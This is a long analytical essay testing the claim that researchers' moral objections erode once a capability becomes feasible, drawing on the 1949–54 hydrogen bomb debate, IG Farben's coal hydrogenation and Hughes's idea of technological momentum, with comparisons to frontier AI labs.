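# Do Ethical Objections Inside AI Labs Survive Once a Capability Becomes Feasible?

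## The claim and how it can be tested

In April 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a US government hearing that people who see something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and argue about it only after the technical success (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). By "technically sweet" he meant a solution so elegant that those who see it want to build it. His remark suggests that the moral objections of people who develop technology weaken because a workable path to a capability has appeared. This report calls this the erosion claim. A capability is anything a technology lets its owner do. It becomes feasible once the people concerned know a way to achieve it that they expect to work with the means they have, even if they have not built anything yet.

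Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped found modern artificial intelligence, used to paraphrase the remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, The San Juan Daily Star reported in 2023. By then he had stopped, and had come to believe that AI systems grew more dangerous as companies improved them. His worry grew rather than eroded as the capability came closer, though one person's change of mind is weak evidence either way.

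For the erosion claim to hold of AI companies, four things have to be true:

1. People held a moral objection to the capability, and not only a technical or a prudential one.
2. A workable path to the capability then appeared.
3. The objection weakened because of the path, and not because of rivals, orders, money or new evidence.
4. AI labs resemble the groups in the historical cases in the ways that matter.

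The claim concerns a tendency, so a single case of an objection surviving or being abandoned cannot settle it. It is easy to confuse with the looser idea that people build whatever they can, but they may well do that while objections remain as strong as ever.

### Kinds of objection

Suppose a company asks a team of engineers to build a tool that identifies strangers from photographs, so that a user can point a phone at someone on a train and get a name. Ana objects that the tool will confuse faces too often. Her objection is technical because it is about whether the tool will work well enough to justify the effort. Ben thinks it would work but expects lawsuits, and expects competitors to respond with their own tools. His objection is prudential because it is about whether the tool would do the company more harm than good. Carla says that people are entitled to walk down a street without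 every passer-by learning who they are. Her objection is moral because she would still make it if the tool worked perfectly, cost little and made the company rich.

A year later, a colleague demonstrates a prototype that finds the right name almost every time. Ana should drop her objection, because it was a forecast that turned out wrong. Ben has to redo his calculation. The demonstration doesn't affect Carla's objection, because she had granted from the start that the tool might work. If she drops it anyway because of the demonstration, her moral objection has eroded.

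Real objections usually mix moral and technical concerns. An engineer may fear that a tool's false matches will get innocent people arrested. The engineer is worried about other people, but the worry depends on the tool making errors, so better accuracy resolves it. By the definitions above, this is a technical objection with a moral motive, and an engineer who drops it when the error rate falls has not compromised their principles.

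People also tend to voice whichever objection they expect to be persuasive. Carla may talk about lawsuits because her manager listens to talk of lawsuits. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that the recorded reasons vary greatly with the source. They examined 91 publicly documented cases in which organisations had abandoned an AI system, and ethical concerns figured in 81 of them. They also surveyed practitioners, who supplied 17 cases, including five in which the organisation kept going with a system that the respondent thought it should have dropped. Ethical concerns figured in three of the 17, while development difficulties, such as missing data or poor performance, figured in 14. The two sets are not directly comparable, since the public cases come from a repository of AI harms and controversies and the survey was very small. In one of the public cases, critics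 had attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, over misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Anyone relying on that statement alone would classify the objection as prudential.

### Erosion, override and revision

If Carla's company ships the face-identification tool she objected to, it may have overruled her. In an override, she still objects, but someone with more authority decides to go ahead.

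She may instead have revised her view, which means she gave up the objection for a reason that bears on whether it was right. For example, she might have learned that the finished tool will recognise only people who have signed up for it, which removes what she objected to.

Having an objection erode feels different from being persuaded to drop it, though observers can't always distinguish the two. Carla objected in March, saw the prototype in June, and was designing the menus by September, but nothing she had learned since March was relevant to her reason for objecting.

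To tell these apart, a historian needs dated documents written by the same people before and after the path appeared. The best evidence of an override is an order from someone entitled to give it, together with dissent that continues after the decision, such as a protest memo, a resignation or a request for other work. The best evidence of a revision is a reason the person gave at the time, provided that it would still have counted if the prototype had failed. If Carla now says that the tool will help blind people recognise their friends, the historian should ask why that reason did not persuade her in March, when it applied equally. If someone could have accepted an argument all along but does so only once the tool works, they probably changed their mind first and used the argument to justify it afterwards.

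Erosion is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because much of the evidence for it is the absence of any order, new fact or news of a rival between the objection and its fading. An admission from the person concerned would help a great deal. Oppenheimer's remark comes close to one, although he was speaking from memory years later. Timing is more useful for ruling erosion out. If an objection faded before anyone saw a path to the capability, the path did not cause the fading. Silence is ambiguous. Carla may have gone quiet because she no longer minds, or because she lost the argument in April and sees no point in repeating it, and only a letter or a diary is likely to show which.

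A further difficulty in nearly every case worth studying is that a workable path rarely appears alone. The prototype that impresses Carla will also impress investors, and if her company can build such a tool, its competitors presumably can too. Money and rivals therefore arrive in the same few months as the path, and if all three came before the change of heart, a historian cannot attribute it to the path alone. The most informative cases are those in which a path appeared while the budget, the rivals and the chain of command stayed roughly the same.

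### Building, using and releasing

Carla's company could build the tool and leave it in the laboratory. It could use the tool itself, say to check who walks into its own offices. Or it could release the tool to others by selling it, putting it in an app or publishing the code. A promise may cover only one of these, so a company that has promised never to sell face identification can build the tool and use it without breaking its word.

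Objections also divide into objections to building a thing and objections to using it. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) interviewed 41 academic researchers about work they avoid, and many insisted on a distinction between producing knowledge and what others then do with it. In his testimony, Oppenheimer similarly recalled debates about what to do with the atomic bomb but no opposition to making it. If people object only to using a thing, the fact that they built it is not evidence that their objections eroded.

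Both company policy and law distinguish between building an AI model and releasing it. Frontier models are the largest and most powerful AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis, and a frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish one, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025)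 adds that the developer must post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. A lab that trains a model and keeps it for its own staff does not have to post this report.

AI labs differ from a government weapons laboratory in ways that could matter a good deal. They sell products, their researchers can leave for a competitor, and a model may acquire an ability from general training without anyone having decided to build it. Some of these differences probably make restraint harder. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on the history of technological restraint, identifies features that seem to have helped people hold back in the past: a long development with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, a single institution in firm control, and public aversion. Maas finds these weaker or missing in AI. If that is right, past cases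 in which objections held may be a poor guide to what an AI lab will do, even if cases in which they collapsed are a fairly good one.

### The missing cases

A collection of well-known cases will contain too many reversals. Biographers write about people who denounce a weapon and later help to build it, but a decision not to start a project often gives them nothing to write about and frequently leaves no document at all.

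Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that out of 100 moral objections to feasible capabilities, 10 erode and 90 hold. Suppose nine in ten of the erosions leave a public record, but only one in ten of the objections that held do. A historian would find nine erosions and nine objections that held, and would conclude that half of all moral objections erode, when the true figure is one in ten.

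Nobody knows the real proportions, but there is evidence that the gap exists. Chappidi and Singh searched a repository of 2,109 entries on AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of abandonment, less than 5% of the total. In 77 of those cases the organisation gave up the system after deploying it, so the decisions not to build, which matter most for the erosion claim, are almost entirely missing. Kempner and colleagues had the same problem studying scientists. They point out that social scientists know how to measure things that happen but have trouble measuring things that don't, so they asked researchers directly what they had chosen to leave alone. CBS News reported that, in an earlier paper from the same interviews, more of the 41 researchers said they were affected by informal or unspoken rules than by formal limits. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation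 of some sanction, so a good part of their restraint came from caution about consequences to themselves rather than conscience.

Historians can also misread the refusals they do find. Maas's essay describes a habit of assuming that if a state passed up a powerful technology, the technology was never viable, and that the state would have raced for it given the chance. Anyone who reasons this way will never find a counterexample to the erosion claim, because they will treat every objection that held as proof that the technology wasn't viable.

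The opposite mistake is to treat every technology that nobody built as evidence that ethical objections worked. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that researchers studying cases where an outcome did not occur should choose only those where it could have. By this rule, a refusal counts as evidence only if the capability was feasible when people refused it. This considerably shortens the lists of technological restraint. Maas's list includes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains, and he attributes many of the cancellations to cost, infighting or doubts that the technology would work. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, a country's standing or public pressure in only a few cases, and not all of those motives are moral.

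AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to gather the missing cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them, which is close to a moral objection that held. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and eleven possibilities not yet investigated. Even the three investigated cases are only partly relevant. Resistance to nuclear power, for instance, came largely from local opposition that grew into national movements, not from the people who knew how to build the reactors.

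A refusal may also be temporary. Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent abandonments because the system had returned or had never been fully withdrawn. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. An objection that has held for fifty years is therefore much stronger evidence of durability than one that has held for two.

### Questions to put to each case

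The hydrogen bomb, a banned class of weapons and an AI company's abandoned pledge have little in common on the surface. The same four questions make them comparable:

- What exactly did people object to, and was it the building, the use or the release?
- When did a workable path appear, and who knew of it?
- When did the objection change, if it did?
- What else changed in the meantime?

The answer to the first question determines whether there was a moral objection at all. The capability must have become feasible before the objectors gave in, and the closer together the two dates are, the less room there is for other causes. It can be hard to date when an AI capability became feasible, because many capabilities improve by degrees and no single demonstration marks the point at which the objectors should have given in. A range of months may be the best possible estimate. Most disputes will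 be about what else changed, since orders, money, rivals and new evidence could also explain why the objectors gave in.

A case is evidence against the erosion claim if the objection was moral, the objectors knew of a way to achieve the capability, and they kept objecting. This holds even if someone overruled them and the capability now exists.

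## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" about the hydrogen bomb, so the erosion claim ought to fit this case better than any other. The physicists involved also left unusually good records, with letters, minutes and diaries from before and after a workable design appeared. Galison and Bernstein (1989) used these records in *In Any Light* to follow the debate from 1942 to 1954, and found that most of the leading figures changed their position, some several times.

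The hydrogen bomb, which the physicists called the Super, was expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. American physicists began discussing it in 1942, but nobody at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, voiced a moral objection to it during the war. Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, told the 1954 hearing that he and his colleagues had started thinking about moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan.

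### Changes of mind before there was a design

In August 1945, days after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a government panel of four senior physicists (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) reported that the technical prospects for the hydrogen bomb were "quite favorable". In September they still advised against building it. Compton explained that "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. This was a moral objection, since it applied even if the bomb worked and won the war.

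The scientists' opposition to the hydrogen bomb did not last. In December 1946 an American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, and by early 1947 Fermi was urging the government to resume work on the bomb. Oppenheimer went along uneasily. By 1947 or 1948 Compton wanted the United States to have the weapon first, and by October 1949 Lawrence was campaigning for it.

None of them had seen a convincing design in the meantime. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 had judged the existing design workable on the whole, but Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent advocate, helped write its report, and Fermi was not persuaded. In March 1947 Fermi said the work needed a theorist as able as Teller but highly pessimistic about the weapon's chances. Galison and Bernstein attribute the reversals to the Cold War, though for Fermi they say only "probably".

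Fear of a rival overcame Compton's objection without a technical breakthrough. This was hardly a revision of his earlier argument, because he had said that losing a war would be better than winning one with this weapon, so the fear of losing should not have changed his mind. He had also allowed that the question might be reopened in ten years, perhaps under an international government, but he reopened it himself after two or three years, when no such government existed.

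### The report of October 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up debris from it in September. Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez began pressing for a crash programme to build the Super. They had allies in Congress and in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The Commission asked its panel of scientific advisers, which Oppenheimer chaired, what to do. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

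The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, but its members disagreed about how firmly the country should renounce the weapon. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex declaring that "a super bomb should never be produced". Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex, which proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

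The members gave reasons of all three kinds:

- **Moral.** The majority wrote that using the bomb would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and thought it "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to start developing it.
- **Prudential.** Owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States. Building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and if they ever used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.
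- **Technical.** Nobody could establish whether a design worked without building and exploding it, which might take many tests. The bomb might also cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage.

Despite the technical objections, the committee gave a concerted effort a "better than even" chance of producing the weapon within five years. Some people accused Oppenheimer's committee of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support an ethical conclusion. Herbert York, a physicist who later became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, cited the estimate in reply, arguing in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it could hardly have been more positive in the circumstances. The members were objecting to a weapon they thought would probably work, although none of them yet knew how to build it.

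They also seem to have worried about what would happen once a workable design was known. The majority wrote that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. That condition qualifies their "never" a little. The passage also suggests that they did not expect others to keep holding back after a successful test.

The depth of the members' own objections is harder to judge. Most of them had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and Galison and Bernstein point out that the committee never explained why work it had endorsed was now wrong. Nine days before signing the majority annex, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi still thought the country had to explore the bomb and could decide later whether to use it, and Rabi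 took the opposite side from Conant. By Sunday, Fermi and Rabi had both signed the minority annex. Several participants credited Conant's firmness for the outcome. But the members stood by their position when they met again in December, after five weeks of lobbying against it.

### Truman's decision

The Commission ordinarily settled questions about new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. This time the commissioners told President Truman in a memorandum that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission" (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They split three to two against the weapon. The military chiefs disagreed, arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to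 disarm "by example".

Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, overriding objections his advisers still held. The elegance of the design cannot have influenced him, because the Teller-Ulam idea that Oppenheimer later called technically sweet was more than a year away. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that at the time of Truman's decision there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed". Galison and Bernstein attribute the decision to Truman's inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson's judgement.

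The day after his decision, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March, the news helped push him to secretly order preparations for producing the bomb, before anyone knew whether it could work. The news didn't change the minds of Oppenheimer, Conant or Bethe.

The Commission's chairman wrote in his diary that the mood was "like a funeral party" when the advisers heard of Truman's decision. Some asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay. Truman had also forbidden officials and advising scientists to discuss the weapon publicly, so their public silence over the following months is poor evidence of what they thought. Physicists outside the government could still speak. Bethe and 11 others had lost the argument about building the bomb and turned to its use. In February, they called it a means of exterminating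 whole populations, but they asked for a pledge that the United States would not use it first.

### War, and then a design

In June 1950 war broke out in Korea, and within months American troops were fighting Chinese ones. Meanwhile, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the existing design would fail. By autumn, according to the Commission's official history, Teller could offer "little more than determination".

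In early 1951 Teller and Ulam had an idea that made the weapon look workable, and a new design was on paper by April. In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting of officials and weapons scientists at Princeton, where Teller presented the design. Teller, who was already suspicious of Oppenheimer, reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new approach. The United States tested the first device of this kind on 1 November 1952.

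The order of events separates two causes that usually arrive together, a war and a workable design. The Korean War began in the summer of 1950, but the physicists had no workable design until early 1951, so anyone who joined the project between those dates did so for some reason other than a promising design. After early 1951 both causes were present, and it is much harder to tell which mattered.

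### The phrase in its setting

By 1953 Oppenheimer had powerful enemies who believed he had kept obstructing the bomb after Truman approved it. They included Teller, several chemists at Berkeley, and Lewis Strauss, who by then chaired the Commission. That November a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the weapon. He lost his security clearance after a hearing in the spring of 1954.

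Oppenheimer made his remark about building first and arguing afterwards while explaining how the 1951 design had changed matters. He added that he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if its authors had known then what they knew by early 1951.

Later in the hearing he explained the phrase more fully. The 1949 programme, he said, had made so little technical sense that people could argue against wanting the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 programme was so sweet technically that nobody could argue about that any more. The remaining questions were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with the weapon once the country had it.

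In this second account, Oppenheimer seems to be saying that doubts about whether the weapon would work made the moral case against building it easier to make, perhaps because people lose little by giving up a doubtful project. Logically, such doubts have no bearing on whether building it would be wrong. Once they had gone, the moral question moved from building the weapon to using it.

Oppenheimer's own conduct does not fit well with his remark that people argue about what to do with a technology only after the technical success. In 1945 he thought the technical prospects for a hydrogen bomb were favourable but advised against building it. In 1952, a year after he had seen the design he called sweet, he sat on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first test and ban all such tests. Its members argued that nobody could develop the hydrogen bomb without testing, and that a ban would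 make the United States safer. Perhaps he had accepted the research but still hoped to prevent the weapon, in which case his objection narrowed after 1951 but did not disappear.

### Testimony under accusation

Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty when he called the design technically sweet, so he had reasons to shape his story. His critics said that he had held the programme back after 1950. The remark helped his defence against that charge, even though it sounds like a confession, because it implied that a good design had won him over at once.

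The cross-examination shows how this pressure worked. In the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's counsel asked whether the committee had opposed the Super at any time. Oppenheimer said that the opposition was not unqualified and permanent. Counsel then read him the sentence that said a super bomb "should never be produced", and he conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. He also testified that Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had not expressed a view before the meeting. Counsel produced a letter, written before the meeting, in which Seaborg reluctantly declined to oppose the weapon. Asked whether his earlier statement was true, Oppenheimer answered, "No, that was not true." He may have forgotten the letter, but his account of 1949 was unreliable on an important point.

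The evidence from Oppenheimer's friends has problems too. Bethe testified that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer would never discuss policy with him. He said he had consulted Oppenheimer about the physicists' public statement but, as far as he remembered, Oppenheimer gave no opinion. Yet two weeks after the decision, Bethe had written to the physicist Victor Weisskopf that he had talked at length with Oppenheimer, who approved of their efforts against the bomb and wanted to keep the issue alive. The letter, which Galison and Bernstein print, is hard to reconcile with Bethe's testimony, and the error in the testimony protected Oppenheimer.

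The transcript is still useful, but when a witness's 1954 account of his motives conflicts with a letter from the period he is describing, the letter is better evidence. Galison and Bernstein also blame over-reliance on the transcript for the common picture of two fixed camps, one for the bomb and one against.

### Fermi, Rabi, Bethe and Conant

Fermi had already changed sides twice when he signed the minority annex. In 1950, after Truman's decision, he changed again and went to Los Alamos to help Ulam with the calculations. The work was then making the bomb look less likely, so a workable design cannot be what drew him back. In 1954 he told the hearing that his opinion had been that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born". An objection of that sort holds only for a time, and Fermi may have felt that the time had passed once the President had ordered the weapon and nobody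 had invited the Soviets to renounce it. He left little evidence to confirm this.

**Rabi** is a more likely case of an objection eroding. In 1949 he signed the annex that described the weapon as evil, yet he later worked as a consultant to a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton. The group moved into its quarters in May 1951, shortly after the new design appeared, so he probably joined when the weapon already looked workable. But he had welcomed the Berkeley physicists' plans only weeks before signing the annex, and his support for renouncing the weapon had always depended on Soviet restraint. In 1953 he warned that the Soviets might match or overtake the United States within a few years. The timing is equally consistent with erosion and with fear of the Soviets.

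Bethe was not on the committee. He had considered joining Teller's effort in October 1949, but changed his mind after a long conversation with Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. In February 1950 he told the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but added that he might reconsider if war broke out. That month he also told a television audience that the only reason to develop the bomb was that the Russians might do so first.

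He began consulting when the Korean War broke out. He told the hearing that his main motive for starting work in the summer of 1950 was the hope of proving the weapon impossible, because "conclusive proof of the impossibility of a thermonuclear bomb" would have been the greatest security for the United States. When the new design showed that the bomb could very likely work, he concluded that "we should have that first and as soon as possible". Asked whether he would have taken a different view in 1949 if the discovery had already been made, he said he might have.

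Bethe changed course because a workable design appeared, and on a literal reading his case supports the erosion claim. But he did not cite the design's elegance as a reason. A design that works for one country can work for another, so the discovery was evidence of what the Soviets might build. His objection had included that exception from the start, before there was a workable design to tempt him, which makes it unlikely that he invented it afterwards as a rationalisation.

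His reasoning still has a weakness. He described Teller's discovery as a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, comparable in kind to relativity. In 1952 he had attributed it to a series of accidents. If the discovery depended on genius or accident, the Soviets were not obviously about to make it too, and the case for hurrying was weaker than he claimed. Teller thought the idea grew naturally out of earlier work, so he had a better reason to fear a race.

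**Conant** changed least. He had been uneasy about the Super since 1944 and had never comfortably endorsed the slow programme. In October 1949 he said that the bomb would be built "over my dead body". When he left the advisory committee in June 1952, more than a year after the design breakthrough, he wrote in his diary of his long connection with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad!!" He may have meant nuclear weapons in general, but this private note, written at the time and not for a tribunal, doesn't suggest that the new design had changed his mind. He held to his objection throughout his service on the committee, which advised the programme's owner.

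### War, rivalry or elegance

The third premise of the erosion claim is that the feasible path itself weakened the objections. This is false of Truman's decision, the reversals of 1947, and Fermi's and Bethe's return to weapons work in 1950. It could be true only of the period after early 1951, when most of the remaining resistance ended.

Galison and Bernstein call the Teller-Ulam idea the real turning point for most of the scientists and say some physicists found the new design attractive in itself. But they give two other reasons for the quiet that followed. The Korean War had already begun to suppress open opposition, and further opposition had clearly become futile. Scientists who stopped protesting because the President had decided and the laboratory was moving ahead quickly had not necessarily changed their minds.

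Some of the opposition had always been technical. Robert Serber, a leading theorist at Berkeley, sided with Oppenheimer in October 1949, but he was already convinced that the bomb as then conceived would never work. A new design gave people who shared that doubt a good reason to stop objecting. From the outside, this would have looked like a collapse of moral resistance, and it left the moral objectors with fewer allies.

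Rivalry with the Soviets explains changes of position better for some scientists than for others. Bethe, Fermi and Rabi had all left open the option of building the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets did. The six signatories of the majority annex had considered the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and argued that atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply. Any of them who later accepted the weapon because of the Soviets had to abandon that argument.

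York's history suggests that the argument was sound. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs. York considered what might have happened if the United States had held back in 1950 and the Soviets had not. He estimated that even if the Soviets had kept to the same timetable, the Americans would have responded to an earlier Soviet test in 1953 and had their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the meantime they would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a very powerful type that they tested in 1952. He thought the Soviets would more likely have taken years longer, because no American test would have shown them that a better design existed.

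York's reconstruction relies on hindsight, and he could not know how Soviet scientists would have fared. It also bears on whether the fear of a race was justified, not on whether people felt it. Physicists in 1951 did not know the Soviet timetable, and people can drop an objection out of mistaken fear as readily as out of justified fear. But the reconstruction does matter for judging their change of mind. If restraint was safe, as the committee had argued, then the new design made the bomb feasible without refuting the case against it.

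Oppenheimer comes closest to a case of feasibility eroding an ethical objection. His written argument against the hydrogen bomb made no exception for a Soviet one, yet he supported the new design within months of its appearance and later said its technical appeal was the reason. He is still a doubtful example of his own rule that people go ahead with technically appealing work. The Korean War and the President's order may also have influenced him, he tried to stop the 1952 test, and he gave his explanation while defending himself at a security hearing in 1954.

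### How much carries over to AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Her four categories are how governments handled a new technology, how rival states behaved, which international institutions might work and how to regulate safety at home. None covers whether scientists' objections last, so Hatz does not directly assess the erosion claim. But several of the limits she reports apply to it.

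Private companies dominate AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons from early on. In 1950 a president with no financial stake in the weapon overruled an advisory committee. When AI researchers object to a capability, the person who overrules them may be an executive whose company stands to profit from it, and commercial pressure can begin long before a government takes an interest. We can therefore learn little from the hydrogen bomb about how objections fare when money is the main temptation. Galison and Bernstein remark that the debate was insulated from larger industrial interests.

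This case also has methodological limits. According to some of the works Hatz reviewed, nuclear history is a single case, its record may be biased, and history provides no direct counterfactuals, so York had to imagine his. Nobody can estimate how often moral objections erode by studying one group of physicists, most of whom knew each other and several of whom deferred to Conant or Oppenheimer.

Hatz argues that the comparison offers useful concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ and it offers no policy to copy. For the erosion claim, the most useful warning is probably Bethe's. When researchers show that a capability is possible, everyone who hears of it has a reason to expect competitors to develop it too. Even if nobody finds the work beautiful, people who object to building it unless rivals might do so may drop their objection once the work succeeds.

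Another difference, raised repeatedly in the reviewed works, is that there is no shared view of AI's risks comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. The physicists of 1949 had already seen what smaller bombs did to two cities, and they had not objected to the Super before that. People in AI companies are mostly objecting to harms that have not yet happened on that scale. That may make their objections easier to give up, or a disaster may yet strengthen them.

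## Technological momentum and the idea that what can be built will be built

By the end of 1950 the American hydrogen bomb programme had a president's order, a budget and a growing staff, but no workable design. A scientist who stopped objecting that year may have done so because the country had already committed to the programme. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called this kind of pressure "technological momentum". He meant that a technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and organisations gather round it.

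Technological momentum is a rival to the erosion claim that feasibility itself weakens objections. If objections weaken because a company has spent years of profits and hired thousands of specialists, the erosion claim is false in that case, even though the company still builds the technology. The difference matters to anyone who wants objections to last, because a board can limit spending but can't undo the knowledge that something is feasible.

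### How a German chemical company came to need a buyer

Hughes introduced the idea in a 1969 article on hydrogenation in Germany between 1898 and 1933. Hydrogenation means combining hydrogen with another substance, in this case under very high pressure. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber used high pressure to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. By 1913 Carl Bosch, an industrial chemist at BASF, had turned Haber's apparatus into a factory process for fertiliser. BASF now had equipment that could contain hot, compressed hydrogen, and people who knew how to run it.

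The First World War gave the company a second use for the process. According to Wetzel, Germany had enough ammunition to last until the spring of 1915 at most, because the British blockade had cut off the Chilean saltpetre used to make it. Bosch promised the army that BASF would make the nitrates from ammonia, and the company later built another large plant at Leuna.

The army's orders stopped when the war ended, but BASF still had the plants and the specialists, and it looked for other things to make with them. It began producing methanol in 1923 and then turned to petrol. Friedrich Bergius had invented a way of making liquid fuel from coal just before the war, and *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) shows how much he owed to the ammonia work. Bergius had spent six months with Haber, adopted the design of Haber's pressure vessel and was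 working at 300 atmospheres by 1910. BASF was building on skills it already had when it took up coal hydrogenation at Leuna in 1925 and 1926, around the time it merged into the chemical giant IG Farben.

Judge Paul Hebert wrote that the fuel project cost "enormous sums", in an opinion at the post-war trial of Farben's directors before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. The Depression and new oilfields then pushed down the price of ordinary petrol. Import duties protected Leuna's product, and motorists resented paying them. The tribunal's records include a Berlin newspaper's complaint that consumers were bearing the cost of "enormous wrong investments". Nazi newspapers attacked the programme too. In 1932 two Farben managers went to see Hitler, who assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme.

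After Hitler took power, an official named Gottfried Feder asked whether Farben could produce more petrol. In testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, a trial witness recalled answering that Leuna had to stop at 100,000 tons for financial reasons. On 14 December 1933 the government removed that limit by guaranteeing Farben a price and a volume of sales. Within a year the head of army ordnance was discussing wartime fuel supplies with the company, which went on to develop aviation petrol for the Luftwaffe, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal.

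Hughes argued that Farben's commitment to hydrogenation helped lead it to this agreement. The company had a working process and needed a customer willing to pay more than the market price, though nothing discovered in 1933 had made the Nazi state a more acceptable one.

The case fits the theory imperfectly. In *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, Hayes calls Hughes's article "excellent and path-breaking" but considers it superseded by his own later book on Farben. Sunk money also doesn't fully explain what happened. A company history from the Nazi period, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal took as evidence, describes Bosch and his colleague Carl Krauch rushing to build the petrol plant between 1926 and 1932, although neither the supervisory board nor the government would have minded a slower pace. The company had an obvious motive in those years to present its haste as inevitable. But if the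 description is even roughly right, the two men were in a hurry before the company had spent most of the money, which looks more like Oppenheimer's attraction to a sweet problem than like momentum.

Farben may also have needed little persuasion. Its directors pleaded at the trial that state decrees had regimented them, but Hebert, in a passage printed by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, found abundant proof of the company's "enthusiasm" for rearmament. A company that expects to profit from rearmament has a reason to sign even if it has no old investment to rescue. Hayes cites evidence that Farben had still not recovered its costs by 1945, so the contract failed as a rescue, though nobody could have known that in 1933.

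It is also unclear whether anyone's moral objection weakened. Few people objected to making petrol from coal; the objection was to the customer. According to Hayes, Bosch opposed the Nazis while laying the basis for their recruitment of the chemical industry. He seems to have kept his opinion of them while the company he headed took their contract, so momentum made his objection ineffective without changing his mind.

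### Between determinism and social construction

*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes two ways of explaining how technology and society affect each other. Technological determinists hold that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, while social constructionists think society shapes technical systems, because engineers could nearly always have built something else.

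His own research on electricity supply gave the constructionists one of their better examples, because it showed that political values had determined the shape of Britain's grid. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into a single cheap system. British engineers were as competent as American ones, but they worked under laws, passed from 1882 onwards, that protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties, and a large power network would have crossed those boundaries.

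Hughes thought that both schools were right about different stages of a system's life. In his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", which the Swarthmore web page *technology : direction : determined* quotes, he wrote that as systems grow they become "more shaping of society and less shaped by it". A review of the book containing the essay, *Does Technology Drive History?*, places momentum midway between the two schools. Outsiders can easily redirect a small new system because it has few employees, suppliers or dependants. It becomes harder to redirect as it grows and ages, because it acquires special-purpose machinery, staff with narrow skills, and a bureaucracy whose members want it to survive.

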